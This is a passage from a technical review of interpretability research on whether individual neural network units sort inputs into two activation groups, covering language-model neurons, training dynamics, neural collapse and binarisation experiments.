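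1. Record every unit's activations on the same 100 million tokens.
2. For each unit in one model, find the most strongly correlated unit in each of the other four, and average the four correlations.
3. Repeat step 2 with random combinations of a layer's units in place of the units themselves. This gives a baseline.
4. Subtract the baseline. The unit is universal if the difference exceeds 0.5.

Only 1,253 of 98,304 units (1.3%) passed the cutoff of 0.5, which the paper acknowledges is arbitrary. The share was 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M, another small language model.

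Universal units usually had a strongly negative average pre-activation, a low firing rate, and very high skewness and kurtosis compared with other units in the same layer. The remaining units typically had a skewness near 0 and a kurtosis near 3. They make up nearly all the units in these models, so a typical unit is probably not like B. These statistics are much weaker evidence against rare second peaks.

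The selection rule may explain part of the difference between the two groups. The correlations are between activations after GELU, which flattens most of the variation below zero. Suppose two units in different models have pre-activations around −3, rising to +3 for the same 1% of tokens, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The correlation between the units is 0.26 before GELU and about 0.88 after it. So the rule is more likely to select units whose pre-activations are usually negative and occasionally very positive, and the activations of such units have high skewness and kurtosis.

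The imaginary pair has two peaks before GELU because its groups are 6σ apart, and a 1% group needs a gap of 4.1σ to form a second peak. But a unit with a long, smooth upper tail could pass the same test. High kurtosis does not distinguish such a tail from a second peak, and the study did not test for a dip.

To find out what universal units respond to, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic yes-or-no labels for tokens, such as whether a token contains a digit. They scored each label by how much of the unit's variance it explained:

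score = 1 − [(1 − β)σ₀² + βσ₁²]/σ²,

where β is the share of tokens with the label, σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances with and without it, and σ² is the overall variance. This is the same quantity as Otsu's η, except that a label defines the two groups instead of a threshold. No label can score higher than the best 2-means cut. A high score means that a label accounts for much of the variation, but as with η it does not require two peaks.

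The universal units fell into several families:

- Unigram units are active approximately when the current token is a particular word or word part. Many have near-duplicates in the same model.
- Alphabet units respond most to a single letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. The researchers found them for 18 of the 26 letters.
- Previous-token units respond to the token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma.
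- Position units vary with how far into the text a token is.
- Syntax units respond to grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms.
- Semantic units respond to topics or contexts. One is active in medical text, such as abstracts from the PubMed database, but not in other text. Others respond to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America.

The medical unit comes closest to a class detector, but it has a second peak in a general corpus only if enough of the corpus is medical. Some of the other families don't divide well into two groups. An alphabet unit has at least three levels of response, and a position unit's activation may change gradually, like unit C's.

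### Context units and language units

In the 2023 study, Gurnee and colleagues had already found units for French text, patents and code in the programming language Go. They searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for single units that could classify text by any of more than 100 properties. The Go unit was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. The French unit was also active on French names in non-French text.

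These units were mostly in the middle layers. In early layers, the researchers found units that responded to many unrelated word pairs. Three such units each responded more to "social security" than to other pairs containing one of the two words. Adding their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers tested. These early-layer units are general-purpose features by the definition used here, since they identify a phrase only in combination.

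*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) compares each unit's full activation distributions in seven languages. It measures the area that each pair of distributions shares, splits the languages into the two groups with the least overlap, and keeps the 1% of units where that overlap is smallest. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gave 2,972 units in which a single language stood apart. For Chinese, 93% of the selected units grouped it with at least one other language, most often Japanese.

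The selected units affect the model's behaviour. Replacing their activations with their average on the other languages made the model much worse at predicting text in the target language, with little effect on other text. Moving randomly chosen units by the same number of standard deviations worsened predictions only about 1% as much.

But those moves were only 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations. If the languages are equally common and each distribution is Gaussian with the same spread, a single language forms its own peak only when it is at least about 3.2 standard deviations from the rest. That gap equals about 2.1 standard deviations of all seven languages pooled, because the pooled spread is larger. Many of these units therefore probably have only one peak, even though the method selected them for their separation.

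Between 63% and 72% of the units for English had a negative average activation on English text, so a threshold at zero misses them. Replacing the activations of these units switched the model's output from English to another language in 75% of cases, compared with 15% for the English units with a positive average.

### Several concepts in one unit

Haider and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should attach concepts to ranges of a unit's activation instead of to the whole unit. For example, when one unit in a Llama model processed news articles, values near the centre of its range for science and technology came from articles about chips. Higher values came from articles that mixed technology with business, and lower ones from articles that mixed it with sport or world news.

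If a unit's activations follow a different Gaussian for each concept, its overall distribution is a mixture with one component per concept. Describing its activations as two groups is then wrong, even when the unit carries a lot of information. With four news topics, for example, the histogram could have one to four peaks.

The evidence for a Gaussian shape within each concept consists mostly of averages. Across five datasets, the average skewness for the Llama model was between −0.003 and 0.007, and the average kurtosis was between 3.2 and 4.0. Positive and negative skewness cancel out in an average, so individual units can be skewed even when the average is near zero. The average kurtosis, however, makes it unlikely that activations within most concepts form two equal, well-separated groups.

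The study also uses "neuron" to mean a component of the hidden state rather than a unit inside a feed-forward layer, so its results are weak evidence about feed-forward units. The hidden state is a sum of contributions from many layers, and sums of many terms tend to look Gaussian. No activation function acts on its components individually, so Gurnee and colleagues argue that there is less reason to expect features to line up with them.

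Haider and colleagues tested their ranges by setting a unit to zero only when its activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of the target concept's mean. The table compares the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, with the drop from setting the same units to zero for every input.

| Model and dataset | Target, whole unit | Other concepts, whole unit | Target, range only | Other concepts, range only |
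| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 14 encyclopedia topics | 81 | 15 | 78 | 2 |
| GPT-2, 4 news topics | 87 | 16 | 85 | 6 |
| Llama, 14 encyclopedia topics | 99 | 91 | 99 | 66 |
| Llama, 4 news topics | 93 | 66 | 94 | 48 |

Using ranges clearly reduces the side effects. Little damage remains in GPT-2, which the researchers had fine-tuned to classify these topics, but the other concepts still lose 48 to 66 points in Llama, which had no such training, so their ranges must overlap more than the researchers suggest.

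A concept can have its own mean and a bell-shaped distribution without having a range to itself. If two concepts have the same standard deviation σ and their means are 2σ apart, a range of 2.5σ on either side of one mean contains 69% of the other concept's values. The means would have to be about 4.1σ apart for the range to exclude 95% of them.

### Default-on units and an exception unit

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, from March 2026, argues that the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small make binary decisions about which tokens need complicated processing, although the signals are continuous.

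The study measures how complicated a layer's processing of each token is by fitting the best linear approximation to the layer's output and taking the size of the remaining error. A small error means that a linear function would have done almost as well as the layer. The study then compares how often each of the layer's 3,072 units exceeds an activation of 0.1 on the 25% of tokens with the smallest errors and on the 5% with the largest.

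In the last layer, seven units were on for 75–99% of the nearly linear tokens but only 16–26% of the highly nonlinear ones. Another unit, N2123, was on for 0.4% of the nearly linear tokens and 81% of the highly nonlinear ones. The paper calls the seven "default-on units" and N2123 the "exception handler". N2123 was on for 94.7% of tokens when none of the default-on units was on, and this rate fell steadily to 0.5% as the number that were on rose to seven.

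This pattern describes how units act together, and the study did not test whether any single unit's activation distribution has two peaks. Its threshold checks offer some indirect evidence. If a unit had two well-separated peaks, moving the threshold within the gap between them would hardly change its firing rate. The table compares the rates at five thresholds with those that a single Gaussian pre-activation with mean 0.65 and standard deviation 0.72 would give.

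| Threshold on the activation | N2123 on | Default-on units on (average) | One Gaussian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 13.1% | 79.2% | 81% |
| 0.05 | 12.2% | 77.2% | 78% |
| 0.10 | 11.3% | 74.5% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 7.9% | 50.9% | 49% |
| 1.00 | 6.2% | 23.4% | 25% |

The average default-on unit has an activation between 0.1 and 1 on about half of all tokens, so there is no gap in that range. A single Gaussian reproduces the average rates to within two percentage points. There could still be a second peak below zero, where the five thresholds provide no information, and averaging over seven units can hide differences between them. But the figures provide no evidence that the default-on units are bimodal.

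The relationship between N2123 and the other seven held at every threshold, though it weakened as the threshold rose. At a threshold of 0.01, N2123's firing rate fell by 96 percentage points from "none on" to "all on". At a threshold of 1, it fell by 23 points.

The random controls suggest that the pattern is unusual. At the standard threshold, the largest drop among 1,000 random sets of seven often-active units and one rarely active unit was 53.5 points, compared with 94 for the real set. In an untrained copy of GPT-2, N2123 was on about 78% of the time regardless of the other seven. However, the real units were selected from the whole layer because their firing rates changed most with the nonlinearity measure, while the random sets only had to match a broad range of firing rates. A stricter control would repeat the selection in the untrained network and compare the best set found there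 with the real one.

The evidence that the decision is binary is also weaker than it first appears. A classifier that used only the on/off states of eight units predicted with 79.2% accuracy whether a token was among the 25% most nonlinear, compared with 78.8% using the full activations. Binarising the units therefore lost no accuracy, but always answering "no" would score about 75%, so even the full activations added only about four points. For predicting the size of the layer's output, the full activations explained 36% of the variance and the on/off states 22%.

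The pattern is related to how much the feed-forward layer affects the model's predictions. Removing the entire layer raised perplexity (here, roughly the number of next tokens the model is undecided between) by 43% on tokens with none of the seven units on and by 10% on tokens with all seven on. Setting only the exception unit, N2123, to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so the unit indicates when the layer matters but is not itself necessary.

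The paper reports that the pattern was weak or absent in GPT-2 Medium and Large. But the units tested had the same index numbers as those in GPT-2 Small, and matching numbers don't identify corresponding units in separately trained models. The larger models could have exception units at other indices.

### Single units as elements of explanation

Whether a unit's activations have two peaks is a separate question from whether the unit helps explain what a model does. Many researchers came to regard single units as too mixed to provide good explanations and trained additional networks to find cleaner features. Two studies from 2026 suggest that single units are more useful than those researchers thought.

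Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They ranked the units by estimated influence on this choice, kept the activations of the top ones and replaced all others with their averages. About 200 feed-forward units were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and replacing only those units' activations removed nearly all of it.

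Earlier comparisons made single units look worse partly because they used the output of the feed-forward layer, which mixes all its units together. Using the units themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Adding a better method of estimating influence made the circuits as small as those built from features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to re-express activations with few active features.

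These circuits show that a few units can be enough for a task, but they don't show that the units' activations have two peaks. The test sentences contrast singular with plural, so the activations of a unit in the circuit may well have two peaks on that dataset. On ordinary text, where most tokens don't involve a choice between singular and plural, the same unit's activations could have only one.

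*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) found that many features in transcoders are close copies of single units, with nearly the same input and output weights. Transcoders are wider networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using only a few active features at a time. In late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, these copies made up 6% of features but 58% of all feature activations. In the largest model, they made up 37% of features and 83% of activations.

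The copies were also more reproducible. When the researchers trained two transcoders with 32,000 features from different random starting points, about 9,800 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of those matched single units. With a million features, about 22,000 appeared in both, and 10,500 of those matched single units. Features that do not match a unit therefore seem to depend more on random variation in training.

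Single units did worse at representing rare word pairs. For 1,500 such pairs, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right pair 76% of the time, while the best single unit almost never was. This agrees with the "social security" example, in which the phrase could be identified only from several units together.

How useful single units are also depends on which part of the distribution one examines. At their highest activations, units scored about as well as transcoder features on an automated test of interpretability, but their scores fell noticeably when the examples came from the whole range of activations. The study treats a unit's positive and negative values as two separate features and counts only the strongest 50 or so activations in a layer as "on". Whether a unit is on therefore depends on how active the other units are at that token, and the cutoff need not fall at a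 dip in the unit's own distribution.

The bimodal distribution that the paper describes is of similarity scores between features and units, not of activations. The scores form one cluster of close matches and another of poor ones, which supports the claim that copies of units are a distinct kind of feature.

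## How training produces units that separate inputs into two groups

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The loss does not depend directly on how many peaks a unit's activation distribution has, so if units come to sort inputs into two groups, they do so as a side effect of the weight changes.

### A constant push in two directions

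For each input, training computes how the loss would change if a unit's activation increased slightly. A negative derivative means that a higher activation would help the network classify the input, and a positive one means that a lower activation would. In a 2019 experiment on MNIST, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer recorded the sign of this derivative in a network with two hidden layers of 512 units. They trained one version with ReLU, one with sigmoids and one without an activation function. During 50 passes through the data, they made 2,350 recordings for 30,000 images, then averaged the signs for each unit and image.

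Histograms of these averages for six randomly chosen units show that the average was either +1 or −1 for most images, so the sign never changed during training. From beginning to end, training pushed each unit's activation up for about half of the images and down for the other half.

The near-equal split may come from the random starting weights. Take a unit in the last hidden layer with activation a. Let wₖ be its weight to the output for class k, pₖ the probability that the network assigns to class k, and y the correct class. With the usual cross-entropy loss, L = −ln p_y, the derivative is

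∂L/∂a = Σₖ pₖwₖ − w_y = (1 − p_y)(w̄ − w_y),

where w̄ is the average weight to the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. The sign depends on whether the correct class has a larger weight than its competitors. Random weights put about half of the ten classes on each side, before the unit has learned anything. The two groups would then consist mostly of whole classes, about five in each, like those of the imaginary unit B.

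### Why the push need not end in two peaks

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer also tracked the pre-activations of three units, one from each version of the network. The values for the two groups of images moved apart during training but still overlapped at the end.

The push can keep the same sign but shrink. Its size is proportional to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the correct class. When p_y is 10%, this factor is 0.9. At 99.9% it is 0.001, so the push is 900 times weaker if the weights are the same. Some derivatives in the experiment became exactly zero at the computer's precision, and the averages exclude them. The push can therefore fade long before the groups are far enough apart to form two peaks.

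The two groups also don't have to be far apart in any one unit for the network to classify well. As in the earlier example with 100 units, many units with single-peaked pre-activations can together classify almost perfectly. Once they do, little loss remains to drive the groups further apart.

A unit uses the same weights for every input, so training can't adjust its activation on each input separately. If no weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs separates the two groups, the unit can't separate them either.

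ReLU adds another obstacle because an input with a negative pre-activation has no effect on the unit's incoming weights, even if a higher activation would reduce the loss. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer suggest that this lets a unit specialise in a subset of the inputs and leave the rest to other units. In the ReLU unit they examined, a threshold separated the two groups much more accurately among images with positive pre-activations than among those with negative ones. They saw something similar in sigmoid units whose pre-activations were all negative, since a sigmoid shrinks the derivative where its curve is flat.

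### Units become more sensitive to class

*Exploring neural network training dynamics through binary node activations* (Haasbroek and Davel, 2020) tracked the on/off states of ReLU units while networks learned MNIST. The networks had one, four or eight hidden layers, with 20, 80 or 320 units per layer. In nearly all of them, the typical unit's firing rate rose very early in training, until most units were on for most images, and then gradually fell.

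They used two measures of how a unit's state Z, on or off, relates to the class Y. Both use the conditional entropy H, the average uncertainty in bits that remains about one variable when the other is known:

- Predictability is 1 − H(Z|Y). It is 1 if the class completely determines whether the unit is on.
- Informativeness is 1 − H(Y|Z)/log₂10. It would be 1 if the unit's state completely determined the class.

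Predictability rose early in training and was higher in deeper layers, where it kept rising. Informativeness also rose, then declined slightly. Haasbroek and Davel conclude that units become more sensitive to class, but that each unit still predicts it poorly. The table gives both measures for the imaginary units, assuming ten equally common classes.

| Unit and threshold | Predictability | Informativeness |
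| --- | --- | --- |
| A (one class at 6σ), threshold 3σ | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| B (five classes at 6σ), threshold 3σ | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| C (ten evenly spaced classes), threshold 4.5σ | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| D (noise), threshold 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D, threshold that only 1% of inputs exceed | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The last row shows a problem with predictability as a measure. A unit that is rarely on scores 0.92 even if its activation doesn't depend on class, because "off" is nearly always the right guess. Firing rates fell for most of training, which could by itself raise predictability. The rise in informativeness is better evidence, since a unit whose activation doesn't depend on class always scores zero on that measure.

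A low prediction score is weak evidence of whether a unit is a detector. An on/off state carries at most one bit, and identifying one of ten equally common classes takes 3.3 bits, so no unit can score above 0.30. Unit A is a near-perfect detector but scores only 0.14, less than unit C, whose activation distribution has a single peak.

The two groups need not follow the labels. Haasbroek and Davel describe earlier experiments in which some training images were corrupted with noise. Each unit tended to be on for either clean images or corrupted ones, but not both.

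### Winners and losers within a class

*Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations* (Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, April 2026) used artificial data to study how units divide up a class. Each input was a list of 500 numbers. Five of them were raised by 1 to form a pattern, and all 500 had Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4. The 30 patterns were grouped into two classes, and the training labels identified only the class. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units.

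In each of the units examined, which were those with the largest weights to the output, activations should have risen for one class and fallen for the other, according to the derivative. Within the first class, activations rose for the patterns with the highest average pre-activations but fell for those with the lowest, as they did for the opposite class. Some units eventually separated patterns of the same class more strongly than they separated the two classes.

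So the losing patterns moved against their own push. Peiffer and colleagues explain this as follows:

1. The network soon classifies most inputs correctly, and their share of the loss shrinks.
2. Most of the remaining loss comes from difficult inputs, whose noise makes them resemble the other class. From about the sixth epoch (pass through the data), these inputs dominate the weight changes.
3. Only inputs that activate a ReLU unit affect its incoming weights. A pattern that often activates the unit has enough influence to keep rising. One that rarely does is outweighed by the difficult inputs and falls.
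4. The random starting weights determine which patterns win in which unit, so different units specialise in different patterns.

The researchers then removed one part of the setup at a time. The split within a class disappeared when the network had only one hidden unit, had no ReLU, or was trained on data with too little noise. In each case, the units separated the two classes without distinguishing the patterns inside them, and accuracy was only about 80%.

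A short calculation suggests why all three ingredients matter. Assume that no two patterns share any of the 500 positions and that each class has 15 patterns. A weighted sum of the inputs can then place m chosen patterns above the other 30 − m by at most

√(5/m + 5/(30 − m)) / 0.4

standard deviations of its noise.

| Patterns the unit favours | Largest possible gap | Gap needed for a second peak |
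| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.7σ | 3.7σ |
| 3 | 3.4σ | 3.3σ |
| 5 | 2.7σ | 3.1σ |
| 15 (a whole class) | 2.04σ | 2.00σ |

A single weighted sum separates the whole classes by 2.04σ, which limits accuracy to about 85%. A network with one hidden unit has the same limit, as does a network without ReLU, which computes only one weighted sum however many units it has. In a network with many ReLU units, each unit can pick out a few patterns much more cleanly. This isn't necessary when there is little noise. At a quarter of the noise, for example, a single weighted sum separates the classes by 8.2σ.

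The table also shows that a specialised unit does not always have two peaks. A unit that favours five patterns has one peak, while a unit that favours a single pattern can have a clear second peak that contains only a fifteenth of a class. Peiffer and colleagues show pre-activation distributions for some units but do not test them for a dip.

### Separation within classes and generalisation

Real classes also contain subgroups, such as roses and tulips within a class of flowers. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, asked whether networks that separate such subgroups also do better on new images. They trained more than 500 image classifiers with different learning rates, sizes and other settings. Some learned the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five subclasses that were not labeled during training.

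Two of their four measures concern single units:

- c₁ is the difference between a unit's mean pre-activation for a subclass and for the rest of its broad class, divided by the sum of the two standard deviations.
- c₃ is the standard deviation of a unit's pre-activation within one class, divided by its standard deviation over all inputs.

Both measures are averages over the highest-scoring units for each subclass or class (30 units in the main analysis). The other two measures apply similar ideas to whole layers.

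Most of the networks classified nearly all of their training images correctly but differed widely on test images. All four measures ranked the networks in much the same order as test performance did. For networks trained on the broad classes, the Kendall coefficient between the rankings was 0.70 to 0.73, and 0.73 means that about 86% of pairs of networks are in the same order. The coefficient for c₃ reached 0.82 on the full CIFAR-100 labels and 0.84 on CIFAR-10. The best of four rival measures, based on how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights, reached 0.47, 0.48 and 0.68 on the three tasks.

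A single unit per subclass was enough to reach a coefficient of 0.69. One unit gradually separated rockets from the other members of their broad class, although the training labels did not make this distinction. Few subclasses had a unit this selective.

Neither measure directly tests for two peaks. If a subclass and the rest of its broad class have Gaussian pre-activations with the same standard deviation σ, the subclass forms its own peak within the broad class when c₁ exceeds about 1.5, which corresponds to a gap of 3σ between their means. To form a peak over the whole dataset, where it makes up one image in 100, the subclass needs a gap of 4.1σ. A high c₃ can come from two separate groups or from one wide one. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer suggest measuring how bimodal a unit's pre-activations are within each class, but did not do so.

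The results are correlations, so they do not prove that separating subgroups improves performance, but they are evidence against the idea that a good network treats all members of a class alike. All four measures tended to increase with depth, but the two based on variance, including c₃, dropped sharply in the layer just before the output. Most of the difference between good and poor networks appeared early in training.

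### Neural collapse

That drop fits a phenomenon called neural collapse. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that when training continues after the network has learned its training images, the last hidden layer's activations for all images in a class move towards a single point, the class mean. The class means become equally distant from their common centre and from one another.

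If collapse were complete, each unit in that layer would take one value per class on the training images. With ten classes, a unit could take from one to ten distinct values. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) point out in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* that rotating all the activations together preserves the geometry of collapse but hides any simple pattern in single units. For example, three classes and two units could give the values in the first two rows of this table. The last two rows show the same points after a 15-degree rotation.

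| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit 1 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Unit 2 | 0.00 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Unit 1, rotated | 0.97 | −0.71 | −0.26 |
| Unit 2, rotated | 0.26 | 0.71 | −0.97 |

Before the rotation, unit 1 takes two values and detects class 1. After the rotation, both units take three values and neither singles out a class, although the collapse is equally complete.

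Collapse leads to single-class units under some conditions. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. The proof assumes unusually simple data, in which inputs point in broadly similar directions within a class and in opposing directions across classes. Early in training, each unit's weights turn towards the mean of one class or reach a region where the unit no longer responds to any input. From then on, each unit that still responds is positive for every training input of its class and zero for all others. Later, its weights turn towards the direction that maximizes the lowest activation in its class, which keeps a gap between zero and the positive activations.

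Such a unit separates inputs into two groups that match a label exactly. With more than two classes, however, the proof only shows that training strengthens an existing leaning, because it assumes that each unit clearly leans towards one class at the start.

The collapse in ordinary networks is less complete than it looks. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network on the five new labels. Each pair appeared to collapse, but clustering the small remaining differences recovered the original ten classes. According to *CÆNL* (2026), theoretical work on shallow ReLU networks finds that collapse can also coexist with poor generalisation when the signal in the data is weak.

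### A penalty that leaves two values

The clearest two-valued units come from the training method of Sbailò and Ghiringhelli, called latent point collapse, which penalises large values in an added linear layer. If z is the list of this layer's values for an image, the loss is

L = −ln p_y + γ‖z‖²,

where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared values and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty pulls every value towards zero, and the pull grows with distance. The cross-entropy term pushes outwards, because larger values make the network more confident in the correct class, but this push weakens as confidence grows. The two balance where the derivative of the whole loss is zero. In the notation used earlier, a single unit's value is then

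z = (1 − p_y)(w_y − w̄)/(2γ).

With the penalty, the push determines where the activation stops as well as the direction in which it should move. Two images of the same class share the weight w_y, so their activations end up at the same value if the network also assigns them the same probabilities. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli argue that as γ grows, each class shrinks to a single point, and all these points are equally far from the origin.

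The researchers trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, for 800 epochs. γ started at 0.01 and rose by 5% per epoch until it reached a million, which takes about 380 epochs. The table adds two other layer widths to the CIFAR-10 results reported earlier, for which the researchers fitted two Gaussians to each unit. The separation ratio is an image's distance to the nearest other class mean divided by its distance to its own class mean.

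| Linear layer | Average distance between the two Gaussians | Separation ratio | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 units, penalty | 30.7 | 360 | 94.8% |
| 64 units, penalty | 19.8 | 299 | 95.0% |
| 128 units, penalty | 16.9 | 239 | 94.9% |
| 64 units, no penalty | 2.2 | 3.1 | 94.5% |

Restricting the units to two values did not reduce accuracy. The small gains in accuracy are less certain, because the researchers chose each network's learning rate by its performance on the test images. Robustness improved much more. In the comparison of the two 64-unit layers on CIFAR-10, the smallest change to an image that altered the network's answer was about 45 times as large with the penalty as without it.

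The extra linear layer also increases the separation ratio. With it, the ratio was 299 on CIFAR-10 and 195 on CIFAR-100. When the researchers applied the penalty directly to the last layer of the ResNet, the ratios were 28 and 6. A linear unit can place its two groups at equal distances on either side of zero, whereas the output of Swish, the ResNets' own activation function, can barely go below zero.

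All images of a class fall in the same peak, but a peak can contain several classes. With 100 classes and two peaks, at least one peak must contain 50 or more. These units therefore resemble B, and the network identifies a class from the combination of high and low values across the layer.

Sbailò and Ghiringhelli say they can't explain why each unit takes only two values. Their derivation predicts one point per class, so a unit could take as many values as there are classes. They suggest that when all points are close to the origin, the optimiser keeps the classes distinguishable by moving them as far apart as possible along each unit.

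The loss cannot explain why each unit takes only two values. Rotating all the points and the output weights together leaves ‖z‖² and every prediction unchanged, so a solution with two values per unit has exactly the same loss as a rotated one with many values per unit. Something else must favour the units' own axes. One candidate is AdamW, the optimiser used in the experiment, which scales the step for each weight separately and so treats those axes differently from other directions. Plain gradient descent treats all directions alike, so repeating the experiment with it would test this explanation.

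### Which conditions favour two groups

The activation function has a large effect. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky derived the typical solutions for very wide networks and checked them in small ones. One test used data with three classes and networks that differed mainly in their activation function.

| Activation function | Typical units in the last hidden layer |
| --- | --- |
| None (linear) | Every unit responds to all classes, in graded amounts |
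| Sigmoid | Large groups of units are each high for the same set of classes |
| ReLU | Three units respond strongly to one class each, and the rest barely distinguish the classes |

Three of the ReLU network's 500 units, or 0.6% of the layer, were class detectors. In the sigmoid network, nearly all units had high activations for two of the three classes and low activations for the third, while a small share had high activations for all three. A survey would probably find far more bimodal units in the sigmoid network, although only the ReLU network had units that each detected a single class.

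The target values also affected how many classes a unit was high for, even with the same inputs and labels. The researchers trained each output of the sigmoid network to be 1 for its own class and a lower number for the others. When that number was 0.1, some units were high for one class and some for two. When it was 0.4 or higher, no unit was high for just one class.

These networks were trained in an unusual way, with added noise and a penalty on the output weights that depends on the size of the dataset. The paper suggests that this penalty explains why such clear patterns had not been seen before. The patterns didn't always carry over to new images. With 100 training images from three CIFAR-10 classes, the sigmoid units separated the training images into clear groups, but not the test images.

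Two well-separated groups are therefore most likely when training restricts the values a unit can take, either through a saturating activation function, such as the sigmoid, or through a strong penalty on a linear layer. The deep ReLU layers that Davel and colleagues studied probably come close to this separation without either, but ordinary training often leaves the groups overlapping. When clear groups do form, all members of a class usually fall in the same group. Few groups match a single class, and in earlier layers a group may contain only part of a class.

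## What happens when activations are binarised or selective units are removed

When a unit sorts inputs into two clear groups, a histogram can't show whether later layers also use the differences within each group, or whether the network uses the unit much at all. Researchers test this by replacing activations with two values and measuring the lost accuracy, by removing units, or by training networks in a way that discourages a certain kind of unit.

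### Replacing ReLU with a two-valued function

In *SHADE*, Blot, Robert and colleagues (2018) assumed that each unit has an underlying two-state variable, which is 1 if a certain pattern is present in the image and 0 if it is absent. The unit's pre-activation indicates how likely the pattern is to be present. Blot and colleagues expected most patterns to occur in several classes, so that only a combination of patterns identifies a class. Their typical unit is therefore closer to the imaginary unit B, which is high for five classes in ten, than to the detector A.

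They needed this assumption for a training method. SHADE adds a term to the loss that reduces how much a unit's value varies within each class. A small batch of images contains too few examples of each class to measure this, especially with 1,000 classes, so the method measures variation within the two states instead. For one unit, the added term is

Σ p(s | y)(y − μₛ)²,

summed over the inputs and both states s, where y is the pre-activation, μₛ is the unit's mean in state s, and p(1 | y) = 1 − exp(−ReLU(y)). This is almost the 2-means criterion, except that an input can belong partly to each cluster. Training with SHADE may therefore push units towards two values, but this is no evidence that ordinary units have two states.

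To test the assumption, Blot and colleagues replaced ReLU in one layer of trained networks with a function that outputs m if the pre-activation is at least m, and zero otherwise. Here m is the average of the unit's positive pre-activations. They then fine-tuned the layers above to adapt them to the new values. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Before | Late layer binarised | Middle layer binarised | First layer binarised |
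| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 64.68% | 64.92% | 62.45% | 61.13% |
| AlexNet-like | 83.25% | 82.71% | 82.38% | 82.01% |
| Inception | 91.34% | 91.41% | 90.88% | 90.21% |
| ResNet | 93.24% | 92.67% | 92.09% | 91.99% |

Accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points for the late layers and by 1.1 to 3.6 points for the first layers. The starting accuracy of the first two networks equals the one Blot and colleagues report for training without any regulariser, so SHADE probably did not cause the result in those networks.

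They conclude that a two-state variable contains most of a unit's information about class. The choice of threshold, m, makes this doubtful. If a unit's pre-activations form a single Gaussian centred on zero, m is 0.8σ and the unit is on for 21% of inputs. If they form two equal clusters at −3σ and +3σ, m is almost exactly 3σ, the middle of the upper cluster, so half of that cluster gets the same output as the lower one. Because the threshold splits one state of a truly two-state unit, the test can't be good evidence for two states.

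Fine-tuning also matters, because the later layers can learn new ways to combine hundreds of bits. But the losses can be larger. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Wu and colleagues binarised lost 13 points even after they retrained its output layer.

### Classifying from signs alone

In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that classification depends mainly on the signs of activations. They write each activation as h = S × M, where S is its sign (+1 or −1) and M is its magnitude. This works for activation functions that preserve the sign of the pre-activation, such as ReLU, GELU, SiLU and tanh (similar to the sigmoid, but with outputs between −1 and 1). Zero counts as negative, so for ReLU the sign is the on/off state that Davel and colleagues studied.

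Their first test uses only the signs in the last hidden layer. To classify a new image, they find the 15 training images whose signs differ from its signs in the fewest places and choose the most common class among them. This classifier has no access to magnitudes or to the network's weights.

They trained 540 models, using three architectures (fully connected feed-forward networks, ResNet-18 and vision transformers), three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), four activation functions, five training-set sizes and three random seeds. In these fairly large networks, the sign classifier was about as accurate as the network itself. In a separate sweep over width and depth, the gap was substantial for shallow or narrow networks and fell below three percentage points once networks were both wide and deep enough. The gap did not shrink perfectly smoothly. On SVHN (photographed house numbers),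 for example, one network with eight layers of 1,024 units reached 82.6% accuracy, while the sign classifier reached about 78%.

For the vision transformers, the signs come from components of the hidden state, so those results provide little evidence about units in the sense used here.

Magnitudes can still be informative even when signs alone work well. With ReLU, the magnitude is the activation itself, and it is zero exactly when the sign is negative, so anyone who knows the magnitudes also knows the signs.

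Many of these units may have only one peak. Göring and colleagues checked for neural collapse and found that in most of their feed-forward networks, activations varied more within classes than between them. If a unit's classes form two equal Gaussian groups with standard deviation σ and means g apart, the variance within the groups is σ² and the variance between them is g²/4. The first is larger exactly when g is below 2σ, which is also exactly when the unit has no second peak. The measurement covers a whole layer, so some of its units could still be bimodal, but the signs worked well in networks where a typical unit may have had only one peak.

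### Why one bit can be enough without two peaks

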